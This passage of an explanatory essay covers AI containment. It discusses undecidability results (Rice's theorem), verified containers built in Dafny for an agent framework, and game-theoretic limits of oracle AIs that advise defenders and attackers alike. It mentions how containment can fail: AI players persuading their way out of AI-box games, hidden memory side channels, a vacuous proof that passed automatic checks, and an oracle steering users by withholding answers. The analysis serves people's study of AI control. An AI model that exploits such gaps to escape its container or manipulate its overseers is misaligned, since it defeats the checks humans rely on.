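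The laboratory could, for example, face a program that tests the even numbers from 4 upwards, looking for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and names compound 19 if it finds one. Mathematicians have looked for such a number since the eighteenth century without finding one or proving that none exists, so nobody can currently say whether the program would ever name compound 19.

The same argument applies to properties other than harm. By Rice's theorem (1953), no program can decide, for every program, whether what that program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof, which uses the same method of building a program that first runs *T* and shows the behaviour in question only if *T* stops.

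### What the proof doesn't rule out

The theorem rules out a judge that is right about every possible program. People may still be able to judge a particular program, and Alfonseca and colleagues note that the halting problem has the same limit.

They also use the busy beaver problem to suggest how hard the individual cases could be. The problem is to find the machine with a given number of internal states that writes the most symbols before it stops. The best known five-state machine writes 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps. When their paper appeared, nobody had proved that this machine was the best possible. In 2024 an online group, the Busy Beaver Challenge, completed a computer-checkable proof that it was. People have therefore solved the five-state case, even though no program can solve the problem for every number of states.

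The paper also defines containment strictly, requiring the controller to block every harmful run and allow every harmless one. A controller that blocks everything is easy to build and lets no harm through. One that displays a number only if it is on a reviewed list is almost as easy to build and lets some useful answers through, but it will sometimes block a harmless answer, as when the reviewers strike off compound 7. The theorem rules out only a controller that makes neither kind of mistake.

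This solves the laboratory's problem with the number-searching program. If compound 19 isn't on the list, the program can't get anyone to make it, so the chemists don't need to know whether the program will ever find its number. If the screen shows only answers ready by ten o'clock, they also don't need to know whether the program will ever stop.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people can verify restricted kinds of programs, such as those that schedule trains. They doubt this will help with a superintelligence, which would need powerful sensors and information about the whole world to work on epidemics, poverty or climate change. This is a strong reason to doubt that anyone could verify the AI, but a weaker reason to doubt that they could verify its container, which can stay simple however complicated the AI is. However, an AI that can only pick from a short list of answers could do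 much less about epidemics. Alfonseca and colleagues warn that the most secure method might make the AI useless.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) draws a more constructive conclusion from the same mathematics. No program can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, meaning that its outputs satisfy a given standard, but developers could build an AI only from operations they have already proved to be aligned. The paper also calls for a guarantee that the AI always stops after a finite number of steps. Developers would have to plan for these proofs from the beginning, so the approach doesn't help with a model that already exists.

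*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* objects to applying Rice's theorem to containment, because the theorem covers only properties of what a program outputs for each input. Two programs can give identical outputs even if one writes a secret into memory and erases it before answering. Anyone who can watch the memory learns the secret from that program but not from the other. Containment therefore depends on how a program works as well as on its outputs, so Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether an algorithm can check for it.

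The paper leaves that question open but gives no as the likely answer, partly because AI players in the AI-box games talked their way out. The games are evidence that people can be persuaded, which is a separate matter from whether an algorithm exists. The example of the erased secret is more useful because it shows why a reviewed list needs a container around it.

### Proving something about the container instead

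Moon and Varshney prove that the software around the AI obeys a fixed policy whatever sequence of actions the AI returns. Because the proof doesn't depend on predicting the AI, it avoids the halting problem and would hold for a superintelligence as well as for a broken random-number generator.

The proof has two parts. The first shows that a simplified model of the software starts in a safe state and that no action, from any state the model can reach, has an effect that breaks the policy. The second shows that every step of the detailed software matches a step of the model, so the software is safe too. Moon and Varshney wrote both parts in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs automatically, then used its compiler to produce a working program.

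They applied the method to PocketFlow, a small framework for building AI agents. Their version accepts four kinds of action. The policy restricts file reads to one folder, allows only approved tools, and limits the number of steps. Dafny checked each part of the proof in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

The laboratory's container could be simpler still, with only one kind of action, "show number *n*", and a policy that *n* must be on the reviewed list. The policy can also depend on what has already happened. If the vapours of compounds 4 and 23 react with each other, the container could block 23 once it had shown 4. This would prevent only the dangerous sequences that the chemists had thought of.

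The guarantee covers only effects that pass through the modelled interface, so it doesn't cover the fan. The software underneath can also fail. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, that went unnoticed for nearly a decade. They recommend adding ordinary isolation around the verified software to limit the damage from such flaws.

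A correct proof can also guarantee nothing. Moon and Varshney used language models to write the formal descriptions and proofs, and checked their quality with three automatic tests. In one experiment, the standard policy didn't fit the program, and the language model left empty a field that the policy referred to. A safety rule about that field was then true because it applied to nothing, and the result passed all three tests. In the laboratory, a similar mistake would be a proof that every number in a certain record is on the approved list, when the software never writes anything to that record.

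The method gives its strongest guarantees when the interface is narrow. If the interface accepts arbitrary commands to the computer, the method can prove little. Text poses a similar problem. A container could limit an explanation to 200 words, but the proof would not distinguish an honest warning about the gas from a persuasive case for ignoring it.

### When an attacker can read the answer too

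So far, only the chemists have used the answer. Mattsson and colleagues study a very well-informed oracle that tries to help a defender without helping an attacker. It can't tell which of them is asking, so both can get the same advice. The attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, and both choose their moves at the same time.

They prove that if such advice lets the defender work out her best strategy in every game, it also lets the attacker work out his in every game. Finding either strategy from scratch can be hard, but once the attacker knows the defender's best strategy, he can find his own in almost all such games by solving a set of linear equations. A warning about compound 19 is similar, because the chemists would learn from it to install an extractor and a poisoner would learn what to make.

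The theorem assumes that the attacker can solve any problem the defender can. The trade-off comes from the oracle's advice only if finding these strategies unaided is harder than solving linear equations, which computer scientists believe but haven't proved. The theorem also covers only advice that is as helpful as possible, so it doesn't show how much harm the oracle could avoid by being slightly less helpful.

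A second model shows what the defender loses when the other player also gets the oracle's answer. A treasure is in one of two places, and the two players each search one. A player who finds it alone keeps it; otherwise they split it. With no advice, each gets half on average. If the oracle tells only the defender where the treasure is, she gets three-quarters on average. If it tells both players, each gets half again. The oracle is therefore more useful if its container lets only the intended recipient see the answer.

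Sometimes the oracle can help by telling everyone only part of what it knows. In another game, there are four equally likely situations. If both players know which one they are in, two favour the defender and two favour the attacker. Revealing everything gives the defender half of the total on average, no better than revealing nothing. Revealing only the situations that favour her gives her three-quarters. This makes it harder to tell why an oracle is withholding answers. If an AI marks certain compounds "undetermined" to keep information from a poisoner, the chemists might suspect it of steering them.

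An oracle can also reveal information by staying silent. In an example by Mattsson and colleagues, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker doesn't know which. Without an oracle, the attacker makes a minor attack and the defender ends up with 2 points. The example then adds an oracle that knows the truth, aims to help the defender and can prove publicly that she is strong. Whenever she is strong, the oracle proves it and the attacker leaves her alone. When the oracle says nothing, the attacker concludes that she is weak and launches a major attack. The defender gets 3 points when she is strong and −10 when she is weak, an average of −3.5. She would be better off with no oracle, or with one that could commit in advance to staying silent.

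Mattsson and colleagues suggest giving the oracle some way to tell defenders from attackers. Developers could vet users, or have the oracle ask follow-up questions that only a defender could easily answer. But an attacker who expected valuable advice could imitate a defender for several rounds to get it. A defender can also become an attacker, because advice that protects her might give her the means to sabotage her opponent.

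They also question whether an oracle could remain the only one of its kind, since building one would suggest that others could be built. Developers would also have to give an oracle roughly the right values before they could rely on it to help attackers less than defenders, yet they confine an AI because they can't be sure what values it has.
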